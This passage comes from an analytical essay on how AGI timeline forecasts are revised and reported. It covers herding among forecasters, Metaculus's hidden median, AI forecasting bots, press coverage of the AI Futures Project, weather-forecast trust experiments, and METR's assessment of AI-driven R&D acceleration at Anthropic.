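Those users chose whether to look, and people who knew little about a company might look more often. In 2015 the researchers therefore ran an experiment with Estimize. For randomly chosen companies, they blocked the page for randomly chosen users until those users had made a forecast. They matched each blind forecast with the one closest in time, within 24 hours, from a different user who could see the page. They kept the 103 announcements that had at least 15 such pairs.

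The blind average was more accurate in 62 of the 103 cases. If the two averages were equally good, the blind one would win at least that often only about 2% of the time. (The paper gives a probability below 0.01%, which a simple count of wins doesn't support.) So the blind average probably does have a real advantage, but it was less accurate in about 40% of cases.

In a pilot covering 13 of these announcements, the researchers also compared the same users' forecasts before and after they saw other people's. Each user made a blind forecast, then saw the others and could revise. In their revisions, users put about 53% of the weight on the crowd's number and 47% on their own, on average. The average of the blind forecasts was clearly more accurate for ten announcements, and the average of the revised forecasts for two. Because of these results, Estimize began hiding other people's forecasts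 from all users in November 2015.

### How better individuals make a worse average

Seeing other people's forecasts can help each person but hurt the group. For example, three people might each have a private estimate with a typical error of ten points, and their errors are independent. If they forecast without seeing each other's answers, the average of their forecasts has a typical error of 5.8 points.

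Now suppose they answer in turn, and the second and third people each give the midpoint between their own estimate and the average of the answers so far. The third person's typical error falls from 10 points to 6.4. But the first person's estimate now also influences the other two answers, so it gets 62.5% of the weight in the final average instead of a third, and the typical error of that average rises to 6.8 points.

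Da and Huang call any such pull towards the crowd "herding", even when it is sensible deference. Their figures suggest that the Estimize users would have been more accurate individually if they had moved closer to the crowd. Among users who could see the page, a forecast ten cents above the crowd's was about 4.6 cents too high on average. Among users who could not see it, the figure was about 7.4 cents. The movement that did occur, however, made the average forecast less accurate.

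A minister's adviser who needs a good personal forecast should therefore look at what other forecasters think, while a panel member whose forecast will be averaged with others should answer before looking.

Later users put even more weight on the crowd's average when it included forecasts from influential users, and the average became less accurate. The researchers identified influential users in several ways, such as by how many forecasts they made or how often others viewed them. Their influence sometimes helped, though. When a company's share price was falling, the final average was more accurate if influential users made low forecasts early, and less accurate if they made high ones.

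Other research is also divided on whether people should see each other's answers. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* describes some studies in which seeing other people's answers might help ground wild guesses, and others in which it might cause herding. Muchnik's *Social Influence Bias* reports an experiment on a news website in which seeing earlier ratings biased the ratings people gave, with unequal effects for favourable and unfavourable ratings. That experiment is weaker evidence about forecasts than the Estimize one because it concerned opinions, which have no correct answer.

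Blinding forecasters to each other's estimates may also help less with AGI than with earnings. Estimize users may each know something different about a company, and that information can be lost if they copy one another. If AI forecasters all rely on the same public measurements, they have less private information to lose.

### The hidden period on Metaculus

Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast at the start of some questions for a different reason, which is to stop bots from earning money by copying it. Metaculus (2022) explained that under the tournament rules it introduced in April 2021, a bot that copied the community median on every question would have finished first in the Trade Signal Tournament and won about 15% of the prize money. Ten such bots would probably have taken most of the prizes while adding no information.

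The bot would have done well because the median is hard to beat. The tournament compared each forecaster's log score with the median's, so a copier always scored zero, and many people who made their own forecasts scored below zero. In November 2021 Metaculus therefore added a period during which the median is hidden. In its hypothetical example, a tournament has three questions and $1,000 in prizes, and the median is hidden for half the time. The copier still wins $68, but it wins nothing if only participation during the hidden period counts towards prizes.

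A cleverer bot could forecast 50% while the median is hidden and copy the median afterwards. Metaculus estimated from two past tournaments that hiding the median for 20% to 30% of the time each question is open would put this bot in the bottom half of the rankings.

Hiding the median all the time would reward skill even better, but Metaculus also wants to give the public a current forecast. Its compromise of hiding the median only at the start protects the first forecasts from the crowd's influence, but not later revisions. On the long-running AGI questions, people make almost every revision after seeing the crowd's date, so a short hidden period at the start would do little to keep today's forecasts independent.

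### How contests reward exaggeration

Competition can also push forecasts apart. The economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen showed in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006) that when only the winner gets a prize, forecasters exaggerate their differences from what everyone already believes.

Imagine 20 people who all think an event has a 70% chance, competing for one prize for the best score. If everyone says 70%, they tie, and each has a 5% chance of winning a random draw for the prize. If one person says 71%, that person wins outright whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. A prize for coming first therefore gives people a reason to report something they don't believe, even if the scoring rule is proper.

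Smaller differences between prizes can have a similar effect. The prize formula that Metaculus described in 2022 multiplied coverage by the exponential of the forecaster's total score. For one question, that works out as the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome divided by the probability the median gave it. Suppose the median is 50% and someone believes 60%. Saying 60% earns an average of

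0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04.

Saying 99% earns an average of

0.6 × 1.98 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 1.20.

In a large tournament, the prize money would be roughly proportional to these figures. Cautious forecasters who want to maximise the expected logarithm of their winnings would still do best by forecasting honestly, but those who want the largest average prize would not. Metaculus has since changed its tournament scoring.

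Estimize awarded points on an exponential scale to encourage aggressive estimates, which may be why its users' estimates differed too much from the crowd's. Such exaggeration can partly offset herding, so a group's forecasts may look suitably spread out even when both habits are present.

Concern for reputation can have the opposite effect. Ottaviani and Sørensen also considered forecasters who want to seem well informed. If their audience takes every forecast at face value, these forecasters gain by moving towards the conventional view, because an unusual forecast that fails makes them look ignorant. A researcher on an expert panel and a commentator seeking readers may therefore distort the same belief about AGI in opposite directions.

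### What AI forecasters' revisions show

The most obvious possible example of anchoring comes from the LEAP panel. When LEAP repeated its question about AI's impact by 2040 after about nine months, roughly three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer on the ten-level scale. AI had advanced quickly in that time, so such small changes could look like a reluctance to update.

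However, sound forecasters would also have moved little. Suppose someone's uncertainty about the 2040 level has a standard deviation of one level, and they expect evidence to arrive evenly over 15 years. Nine months should then resolve 5% of the variance, so their forecast should typically move by about √0.05, or 0.22 levels. A quarter of respondents moved by more than a full level, which is harder to explain than the small changes. They moved in both directions, which suggests that some of them answered carelessly in one round or reconsidered what the levels meant.

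A third round would allow only a weak first attempt at Nordhaus's test. The experts' average rose by 0.20 levels, so if it behaved like the economists' average, it would rise by about another 0.08 in the next round. Chance could easily produce a change of that size among a few hundred people. Asking many different questions in each round would be more informative than asking this one more often.

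Todd gives a more specific account of slow updating. By early 2025, AI had been progressing faster than its earlier trend for about a year, and Todd often set forecasts halfway between the old and new trends. Progress then stayed on the faster trend, so those forecasts were too low. For example, Todd forecast that the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 would be 32%, but AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025.

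A forecaster with k = 0.5 would move halfway to the new trend, but that was also a reasonable response to not knowing which trend would last. If the old trend implied a score of 20%, the new one implied 60%, and both seemed equally likely to continue, the expected score would be 40%, which would be off by 20 points whichever trend continued. Todd's error is evidence of anchoring only if the faster trend already deserved much more than half the weight, and Todd thinks that was unclear at the time. By the end of 2025, Todd had moved to the faster trend and was forecasting more accurately, which looks more like learning than stubbornness. However, Todd also admits giving too little weight to the chance that progress would accelerate further.

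The Metaculus median for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 fell by 23.3 points and ended 1.7 points too high, so not all AI forecasts have moved too slowly. The remaining error was 7% of the revision, which corresponds to a k of about 0.93. The last forecast came late in the year, when the answer was nearly known, so this one question shows little about how quickly forecasters reacted earlier.

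Kokotajlo's main revisions moved the dates later three times in 2025 and then earlier three times in 2026, so four of the five revisions after the first went in the same direction as the one before. If each direction had been decided by a coin toss, at least four of the five would have matched the previous one about 19% of the time. The milestones also changed over that period, which weakens the evidence further.

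Kokotajlo has also described deferring to others. In August 2026, Kokotajlo used a five-month doubling time for coding uplift instead of the 3.5 months that Anthropic's staff surveys suggested, partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's views. With a 3.5-month doubling time, the AI Futures Project's simple model would have put the Automated Coder in about November 2027 instead of May 2028.

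Kokotajlo had good reasons to defer. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, and Lifland and Greenblatt had studied the same subject. But within three months, METR's estimates suggested that progress had sped up more than the group expected, so the shorter doubling time may have been closer to the truth. This one case can't show whether Kokotajlo defers too much in general.

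Deference reduces the number of independent opinions in the group. If Kokotajlo's estimate already includes Lifland's, a reader who averages their two forecasts counts Lifland's view more than once. But Kokotajlo gave both the figure from the surveys and his final one, so readers can undo the adjustment and see what difference it makes.

Forecasts in the group also move together because of shared evidence. A forthcoming test of research taste by P-Zero Research led Lifland to raise two of the model's inputs and influenced Halstead's estimates too. Kokotajlo didn't change the corresponding inputs because they were already higher or about the same. Three people responding to the same test aren't necessarily herding. Lifland may also have anchored on results from the simplified uplift model, having seen them before setting that model's inputs.

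### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can reread the news and revise a forecast at any hour, so they don't need to leave an old forecast unchanged for lack of time. The best of them now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* bases the conclusion in its title on the institute's own benchmark. In Metaculus' competitions, according to Wilson, the team of top bots trailed professional forecasters by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by a statistically insignificant 0.26 in summer 2026.

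A team of all 274 bots did much worse that summer, trailing the professionals by 12.08 points. If the bots had been equally good and had made independent errors, the larger team should have been more accurate. Weak bots probably dragged the average down, but shared errors would also limit how much the extra bots could help. If the errors of any two bots have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten equally good bots reduces error as much as averaging 1.8 independent ones, and averaging 274 reduces it only as much as averaging 2.0. At that correlation, adding 264 bots as good as the first ten would have barely improved the team's accuracy.

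Bots built on the same model share its training data and its mistakes, so their forecasts are likely to be correlated. Metaculus surveyed 39 developers after its autumn 2025 tournament and concluded that, with everyone using frontier models, the main differences came from scaffolding, the software that controls what a model searches for and how its answers are combined. When a company replaces a model, every bot that uses it may revise its forecast on the same day without any news about the event.

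Bots may also copy the same public forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites a Forecasting Research Institute finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the numbers it was shown. If an AI relies so heavily on a market price, its forecast will move whenever the market does. A reader who sees both numbers rise might think that two sources agree when there is only one. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in doubting AI ones, and the GPT-4.5 finding may not apply to the best current systems. But Good Judgment is right that a high score alone can't show whether a system has worked out its own answer.

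Forecasters' good performance on other subjects hasn't carried over to forecasts about AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes.

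The human and machine failures can't be assumed to be independent, because the machines may have copied the humans, or both may have extended the same trends without information about what unreleased models could do. Some experts Alexander consulted doubt there is a problem at all. Events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, so a single surprise proves little. Misses in the same direction year after year are harder to dismiss, although one surprise about the speed of progress could produce many of them.

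Nobody has yet shown how much AI forecasts move together because they come from the same models. Researchers could measure this by comparing how closely revisions are correlated among bots that use the same model and among bots that use different ones, on the same questions and days. If the correlation were much higher among bots with the same model, after allowing for similar scaffolding, the shared model would be the likely cause.

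### Telling herding from shared information

The most useful change would be to record each person's private estimate before any discussion. Organisers would then show people the crowd's forecast and the reasons behind it, let them revise, and keep both answers. They could publish the averages of both the private and the revised estimates, and track which is more accurate over time. Small groups such as the AI Futures Project could do the same by having each author write down every input before hearing the others' views.

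Recording both answers shows how far people moved, but they may have moved for good reasons. To find out why they moved, organisers could show last round's median to a random half of a panel and withhold it from the rest. If both halves moved equally after a new METR result, they were probably responding to shared news. If only the half that saw the median moved towards it, the median would have caused the shift. Organisers could then use later outcomes to check whether following the median had made individuals more accurate and the average less accurate, as happened on Estimize.

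Organisers could test for anchoring in the same way, by reminding a random half of the panel of their previous answers and asking the other half to start afresh. If the reminded half stayed closer to their old numbers and had larger errors, the reminder would have caused harmful anchoring. If they stayed closer but had smaller errors, it would have prevented careless changes.

Either experiment would need many questions. In LEAP, 264 people answered the 2040 question twice, and the standard deviation of their changes appears to be about 0.9 levels. If they were split into two groups of 132, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.11 levels between the groups' average changes. An effect would have to be about twice that size to be distinguishable from chance, which is about as large as the experts' whole revision of 0.20 levels.

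AI forecasters are much easier to test than people, who can't forget the crowd's forecast once they've seen it. A developer can run the same bot twice on the same news, once with market prices and once without, and repeat this on thousands of questions. The difference between the two sets of forecasts would measure how much the bot relies on the price, and comparing both sets with the outcomes would show whether that reliance made it more accurate.

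## Whether frequent revisions inform or confuse the public and policymakers

Even a sound revision can mislead people who hear about it late or only in part. Many voters and officials learn about AI forecasts from news stories, which tend to name one forecaster and give one year. Whether frequent revisions help them depends on how forecasters publish the changes and how people react to a source that often changes its forecast.

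### The case for revising in public

Old forecasts keep circulating after new evidence has made them outdated. Todd found that AI had progressed faster over the previous 18 months than most forecasts had predicted, so an official still relying on one of those forecasts in October 2026 would probably have underestimated what AI could already do.

Prompt revision limits the harm done by outdated forecasts. METR published its estimate of faster progress at Anthropic on 5 November 2026. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that the estimate, taken naively, pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected (Häggström, 2026, *Crunch time is now more than ever*). The AI Futures Project published new dates on 10 November instead of waiting for its next quarterly update.

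Revising openly may also earn trust, because it shows that forecasters respond to evidence. Kokotajlo and colleagues subtitled their April update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The group wants AI development to slow down, but in 2025 it published later dates, which made that case less urgent. It would have had little reason to publish them if it were picking dates for their effect.

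Withholding a revision can backfire. In October 2016, forecasters warned on a Wednesday that historic winds would hit western Washington State that Saturday. By late Friday the chance of an extreme storm was clearly falling, but they didn't immediately downgrade the public forecast. According to Burgeno and Joslyn (2020), in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, they were trying to protect public trust by staying consistent. Saturday turned out to be just windy, and critics across the country called the warning a gross exaggeration.

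### The case against frequent revision

Someone who sees a predicted date move later and then earlier within a year can't easily tell whether the forecasters learned something or were guessing all along. Burgeno and Joslyn cite research in which consumers treated consistency between two estimates from the same source as a sign of skill.

Frequent revisions also give people more numbers to choose from. An opponent of AI regulation can quote the AI Futures Project's dates from January 2026, a supporter of a pause can quote those from November, and both will be quoting the same group accurately. People can already choose from widely varying estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists figures from 10–20% (Geoffrey Hinton) to 99.99% (the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy), and quotes Hinton's view that anyone who gives such a number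 is "really just making a wild guess".

Some of the published years aren't forecasts. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group is therefore associated with three years: 2027, once its most likely year; 2034, which came from its model; and 2040, a policy goal. A casual reader could easily take these for three successive predictions.

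The group also publishes its forecasts and recommendations in the same documents. Its November update called for an industry-wide pause, so readers who dislike that idea have a reason to distrust the forecast dates. A government department that needs two years to recruit and train AI evaluators can't restart its plans every quarter.

### One forecast in the press

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the AI Futures Project had pushed back its dates. The Guardian's story, which the Irish Examiner also ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, opened by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" the timeline for AI doom. It gave 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence.

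Other outlets were less careful. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called Kokotajlo a "leading AI doomsayer" in the line below its headline. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), from the business magazine Inc., said Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, AI kills everyone in only one of the two endings, and not until 2030.

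Lifland and colleagues complained about three kinds of error:

- Some articles implied that the group had been confident that a milestone would arrive in 2027.
- Some compared 2027, the group's old most likely year, with a newer figure that was closer to a median.
- Some attributed the forecast on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although by default the site used Lifland's inputs.

The 2034 date seems to have come from that default setting. A reader comparing 2027 with 2034 would have seen a seven-year delay, but Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by less than three years, from 2028 to the end of 2030.

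The complaint was justified, but the group had made the mistake easy to make. It had put its most likely year in the scenario's title, and it admitted that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario's website explaining that their medians were somewhat later than 2027. The Guardian did mention that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines, but that sentence was in the middle of the article and could do little to offset the year in the title.

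By October the group had moved its dates earlier twice, but *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still presented the January story as Kokotajlo's current view. The article reported that his median for AGI had moved from 2027 to 2034. His median had been 2027 only until early 2025, and 2034 appears nowhere in the group's record of it. Further down, the article gave 2034 as the date for superintelligence instead. It also quoted an AI test result from September 2026, so its evidence about AI was up to date even though its forecast was old.

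A careful reporter might also have made part of this mistake, because in September 2026 the *AI 2027* website still linked the words "our latest forecasts" to a forecast from January.

On 19 November the news site Defense One published Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*. According to its headline, experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. Nextgov, which covers government technology, also ran the article.

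| Date | What readers were told | What Kokotajlo was forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Superintelligence in 2034 | AGI by December 2030 (median) |
| October 2026 | AGI in 2034 | Automated Coder by November 2027 (median) |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence possibly in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher probably in 2027 |

Someone who read only the last two articles would have seen the expected date jump by seven years in 38 days. The forecasters had changed their minds far less, since most of the jump came from an old number and from headlines about different milestones. The phrase "may arrive" also gives no probability, so it would be equally true at 5% and at 60%.

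### Experiments with changing weather forecasts

Burgeno and Joslyn tested how people react to changing forecasts in three experiments with psychology students at the University of Washington. The students advised schools on whether to close because of snow, and were supposed to advise closing if they expected at least six inches. In each round they saw forecasts on Monday and Tuesday for Wednesday's snowfall, made their decision, and then learned how much snow had fallen.

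Students lost two points for closing a school and six for keeping it open in heavy snow, and they could exchange leftover points for cash. In half of the main rounds the Tuesday forecast differed from Monday's, and in half it was wrong by two inches. The researchers combined these conditions to separate the effect of a changed forecast from that of a wrong one.

The students rated their trust on a six-point scale. The table shows how far the average rating fell.

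| Cause of lower trust | Experiment 1 (363 people) | Experiment 2 (162 people) | Experiment 3 (158 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday's forecast was wrong | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| The forecast had changed | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| The forecast had changed, rated before the outcome | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.32 |

A wrong forecast did more damage than a changed one every time. The standardised effect sizes were 0.69 to 0.79 for errors and 0.24 to 0.61 for changes. Before the outcome was known, the effect of a change was 0.17 to 0.39.

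Students trusted forecasts that changed to the right answer more than forecasts that stuck with a wrong one, by 0.29 points in the first experiment and 0.19 in the second. In the third, the gap was only 0.10 and could have been due to chance.

Changes seem to have hurt trust more when they affected the decision. In the third experiment every change crossed the six-inch line, while in the other two only half did. The researchers didn't test this directly, but the pattern suggests that moving an AGI forecast from 2060 to 2050 would hurt trust in a forecaster less than moving it across the date of an election or the end of a spending plan.

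The students also used the changes well. An extra inch in Tuesday's forecast raised their own estimates by about 0.8 inches, while an extra inch in Monday's raised them by at most 0.13 inches. They were more cautious when the forecast had changed. In the second experiment, when the latest forecast was four inches, they closed schools 23% of the time if it had changed and 9% if it had not.

Earlier research had found that people expect a revised forecast to keep moving in the same direction, so a report that AGI has been delayed might lead readers to expect further delays. The students showed little sign of this. In the two experiments where the researchers checked, no more than 12% of estimates went beyond the latest forecast in the direction of the change.

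A later experiment with more realistic forecasts found instead that changes slightly increased trust. In *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2023) gave 398 students 130 pairs of forecasts based on records of a snowstorm in February 2017. The forecasts in some pairs differed by as much as eight inches. Each extra inch of change lowered the odds of a worse trust rating by about 7%, while each extra inch of error raised them by about 15%.

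The researchers suggest that the changes helped people by alerting them to uncertainty. Another possible reason is that changes looked pointless in the first three experiments, where a changed Tuesday forecast was right exactly as often as an unchanged one. The four experiments give no clear answer on whether changing a forecast reduces trust, but they all show that being wrong does.

### What carries over to AI

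A weather forecaster whose revised forecast proves right is rewarded within days, but someone who revises an AGI date may lose trust immediately and wait decades for the outcome that would justify the change. The ratings students gave before they knew the outcome are therefore the closest match to AI forecasts, and in those ratings trust fell by 0.14 to 0.32 points. In the 2023 experiment, however, trust rose slightly even before the outcome was known.

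Even those ratings came from students who, by the second round, had seen how an earlier forecast turned out and could judge how far to rely on the next one. Readers of AGI forecasts don't get that feedback. Forecasters could partly make up for this by publishing predictions about the coming year alongside their long-range dates, so that readers see some results.

The experiments also measured only what the researchers call calculative trust, which concerns whether a forecast is good enough to rely on. They did not measure relational trust, which concerns the forecaster's intentions, and participants had no reason to suspect the weather service's motives. Many arguments about AI dates are about motives. Critics accuse companies of exaggerating to attract investors and safety groups of exaggerating to win support for regulation.

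Reputation may also matter more for AI forecasts. Each fictional weather service in the first three experiments gave only six forecasts, and distrust built up over the series in only one of 24 cases. Kokotajlo has been publishing predicted dates for AGI for years, so readers who remember the earlier ones may judge him as well as his latest number.

### How officials have used AI timelines

The best-known example is US Vice-President JD Vance, who read *AI 2027*, according to Axios. He also appeared to refer to it in a May 2025 interview about competition with China, according to the Irish Examiner.

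Vance's reaction is evidence that the scenario got his attention, but not that it changed any policy. It also isn't evidence about the effect of revisions, because he was reacting to the original version. An official who already wanted to stay ahead of China could read the scenario as a reason to hurry, although its authors later called for slowing down.

Showing that a revised date influenced an official would require knowing what the official wanted before the revision, whether they changed course afterwards, and whether something else could explain the change. A senator who called for a pause in mid-November 2026, for example, might have been responding to METR's report and never have seen the AI Futures Project's new dates. Even a public statement that cites a revision would be weak evidence, since politicians often look for support after making up their minds.

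Some arguments about AI's risks hardly depend on the forecast date. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* used the scenario to argue that the US must deal with those risks now, whether superintelligence arrives "in one year or ten". The organisation's founder, Thomas Larsen, co-wrote the scenario, so it wasn't an independent judge. After winning re-election in November 2026, Senator Jon Ossoff attacked technology leaders who warn that their own AI could cause human extinction. The passage that Nextgov quoted mentions no date.

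A revised date should matter most to officials choosing between a quick measure and a slow one. A law that takes three years to pass and enforce will come too late if AI that can automate research is likely next year, but it might be the better choice if such AI is likely in 2040.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments also get advice that doesn't centre on a date, such as the International AI Safety Report, in which a large international group of experts reviews the evidence on what AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. The first edition came out in January 2025. Its writers added shorter "Key Updates" between the yearly editions because AI was changing too fast for an annual report to keep up. The October 2025 update covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the November update covered safeguards and risk management. The second full edition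 followed in February 2026.

The way people cite the report shows why it needs updates. In September 2026, Axios relied on the 2026 edition, then seven months old, for the claim that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. The claim might still have been true, but the report couldn't have assessed any model released since February.

This approach avoids some of the trouble with AGI dates. An update that adds new evidence about hacking or biology doesn't produce headlines about experts changing the date of doomsday. But officials who need a date for planning must still get one elsewhere.

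### Better ways to publish a revision

Putting probabilities ahead of a single predicted date has the most experimental support. In the 2023 experiment, half the students also saw the chance of at least six inches of snow. Seeing this probability lowered the odds of a worse trust rating by about 20%, reduced the damage from wrong forecasts and led to slightly better decisions.

The penalty was two points for closing a school and six for wrongly keeping it open, so closing made sense whenever the chance of heavy snow was above 2/6, or 33%. Nobody can tell from a forecast of "four inches" whether the chance is above that threshold. An official can reason the same way about AI. If preparing for a milestone costs a tenth as much as being caught unprepared, and preparation would prevent the whole loss, it is worth doing at any probability above 10%, so a revision from 30% to 60% makes no difference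 to the decision.

Comparing probabilities for the same event can also show that forecasters disagree less than they seem to. In November 2026 Kokotajlo expected superintelligence within a year or so, while the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. But in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Kokotajlo gave more than 50%, and Erdil about 20%, to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert. They agreed that society needed a serious plan either way.

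The benefit appeared when the researchers had adjusted the probabilities to roughly match how often heavy snow fell. In the first of the 2020 experiments, heavy snow followed half the time whatever probability the students saw, and adding probabilities made no significant difference to trust. Nobody can yet show that AGI probabilities are reliable, so the benefit may be smaller for them. The experiment also tested the chance of passing a threshold, whose nearest equivalent in AI is a statement such as "a 40% chance by the end of 2028" rather than a range of dates.

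The evidence for marking forecasts with an expiry date is indirect. Students who saw Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts, each labelled with its day, relied almost entirely on Tuesday's. People seem to handle a replaced forecast well when they know it has been replaced. Readers in October 2026 did not have that information. If January's forecast had said "check for a newer version after April 2026", reporters would have had a clear reason to look for one.

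Version numbers would help for the same reason, and they take very little effort to add. The AI Futures Project already puts dates in the web addresses of its forecasts, so anyone can find an old one. It should also make sure a link to the "latest" forecast always opens the newest one. Burgeno and Joslyn's experiments didn't test version numbers or expiry dates, so we can only guess whether either affects trust.

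They didn't test the effect of stating why a forecast changed either, but there is a good practical argument for doing so. A reader who knows that a date moved because of a software bug will draw a different conclusion from one who knows that it moved because AI progress sped up. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues named METR's report as the biggest single influence on their new dates. Forecasters should write down the cause immediately, since even Lifland has forgotten why some earlier dates moved.

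A fixed schedule makes it easier to see when a forecast is out of date, and it stops forecasters from choosing a convenient moment to revise. But a strict schedule would force them to leave up numbers they no longer believe. The AI Futures Project and the International AI Safety Report have both settled on regular editions with extra updates in between. Forecasters could keep the extra updates from becoming constant by announcing in advance what would trigger one, such as a change of more than ten percentage points in the chance of a milestone within two years.

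## Whether AI companies should act on forecast dates or measured thresholds

AI companies need to know when to tighten security, hire more safety staff or hold back a model. They can prepare by the date when forecasters expect a dangerous ability to arrive, or they can choose a threshold in advance, such as a test score or a rate of progress, and act when a measurement crosses it. Deciding whether a threshold has been met can still involve a forecast, even though thresholds seem to avoid the problem of moving dates. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met one of its thresholds, and it based the announcement partly on a forecast.

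### A rule for acting on a moving forecast

Suppose a company can run a year-long programme of extra safety work that costs 1 and avoids a loss of 10 if a dangerous milestone arrives during that year. If the chance of arrival is p, the programme avoids an average loss of 10p, so it again breaks even when p is 10%.

At the start of each year, the company's forecasters estimate the chance that the milestone will arrive in the next 12 months. Their four forecasts are 6%, 14%, 8% and 20%, and the milestone hasn't arrived by the start of the fourth year.

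| Year | Forecast | Expected loss without the programme | Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.6 | Don't prepare | 0.6 |
| 2 | 14% | 1.4 | Start | 1.0 |
| 3 | 8% | 0.8 | Stop | 0.8 |
| 4 | 20% | 2.0 | Start again | 1.0 |

The total is 3.4, compared with 4.0 if the company runs the programme every year and 4.8 if it never runs it. Although the company reverses its decision every year, it still does better than it would by ignoring the forecasts.

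Reversals usually cost something, though, because a company must recruit people and later let them go. If each start or stop costs 0.3, the three changes add 0.9 and the total rises to 4.3. Keeping the programme going in year 3 would have cost an extra 0.2 that year but saved 0.6 on stopping and restarting, lowering the total to 3.9.

The company can't know next year's forecast, but it can allow for the cost of switching, which is 0.6 for a start and a later stop. If it expects a programme to last about two years, that is 0.3 a year, so starting is worthwhile only when 10p is above 1.3, or p is above 13%. Stopping for two years saves 1 − 10p a year but also costs 0.3 a year, so it is worthwhile only when p is below 7%. Between 7% and 13%, the company should carry on with whatever it is already doing. Under this rule, it would have started in year 2 and continued, at the lower cost of 3.9.

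The gap between the levels should be wider when changes are expensive and narrower when they are likely to last. If the company expected each change to last six years, the levels would be 11% and 9%. A company that acts on measurements also needs two levels, because a noisy score can cross a single level several times in a few months.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest test so far of a measured threshold. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development (R&D).

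METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

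Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at about double the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. This score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, but that estimate depends heavily on the analysts' methods.

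| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. Most of the other methods fitted the data about equally well, so the range from 1.1 to 2.9 better shows how uncertain the benchmark-based estimate is.

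METR got a lower figure when it included other developers' models, and it offered two explanations. The method may have understated Anthropic's earlier scores, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

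Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it intended to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa.

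The reason may be sound, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace could help its competitors do the same. But without those details, the public has to trust METR's judgement about whether the company has crossed a threshold. That trust is easier to justify because METR controlled its own conclusions and could disclose where redactions mattered. However, METR also warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

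### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
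- The acceleration can plausibly be put down to AI automating research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

METR describes this as an early warning threshold. When a model crosses it, that is a sign that research is speeding up in a way that could soon become dangerous, even if the risk of catastrophe from that model is still low.

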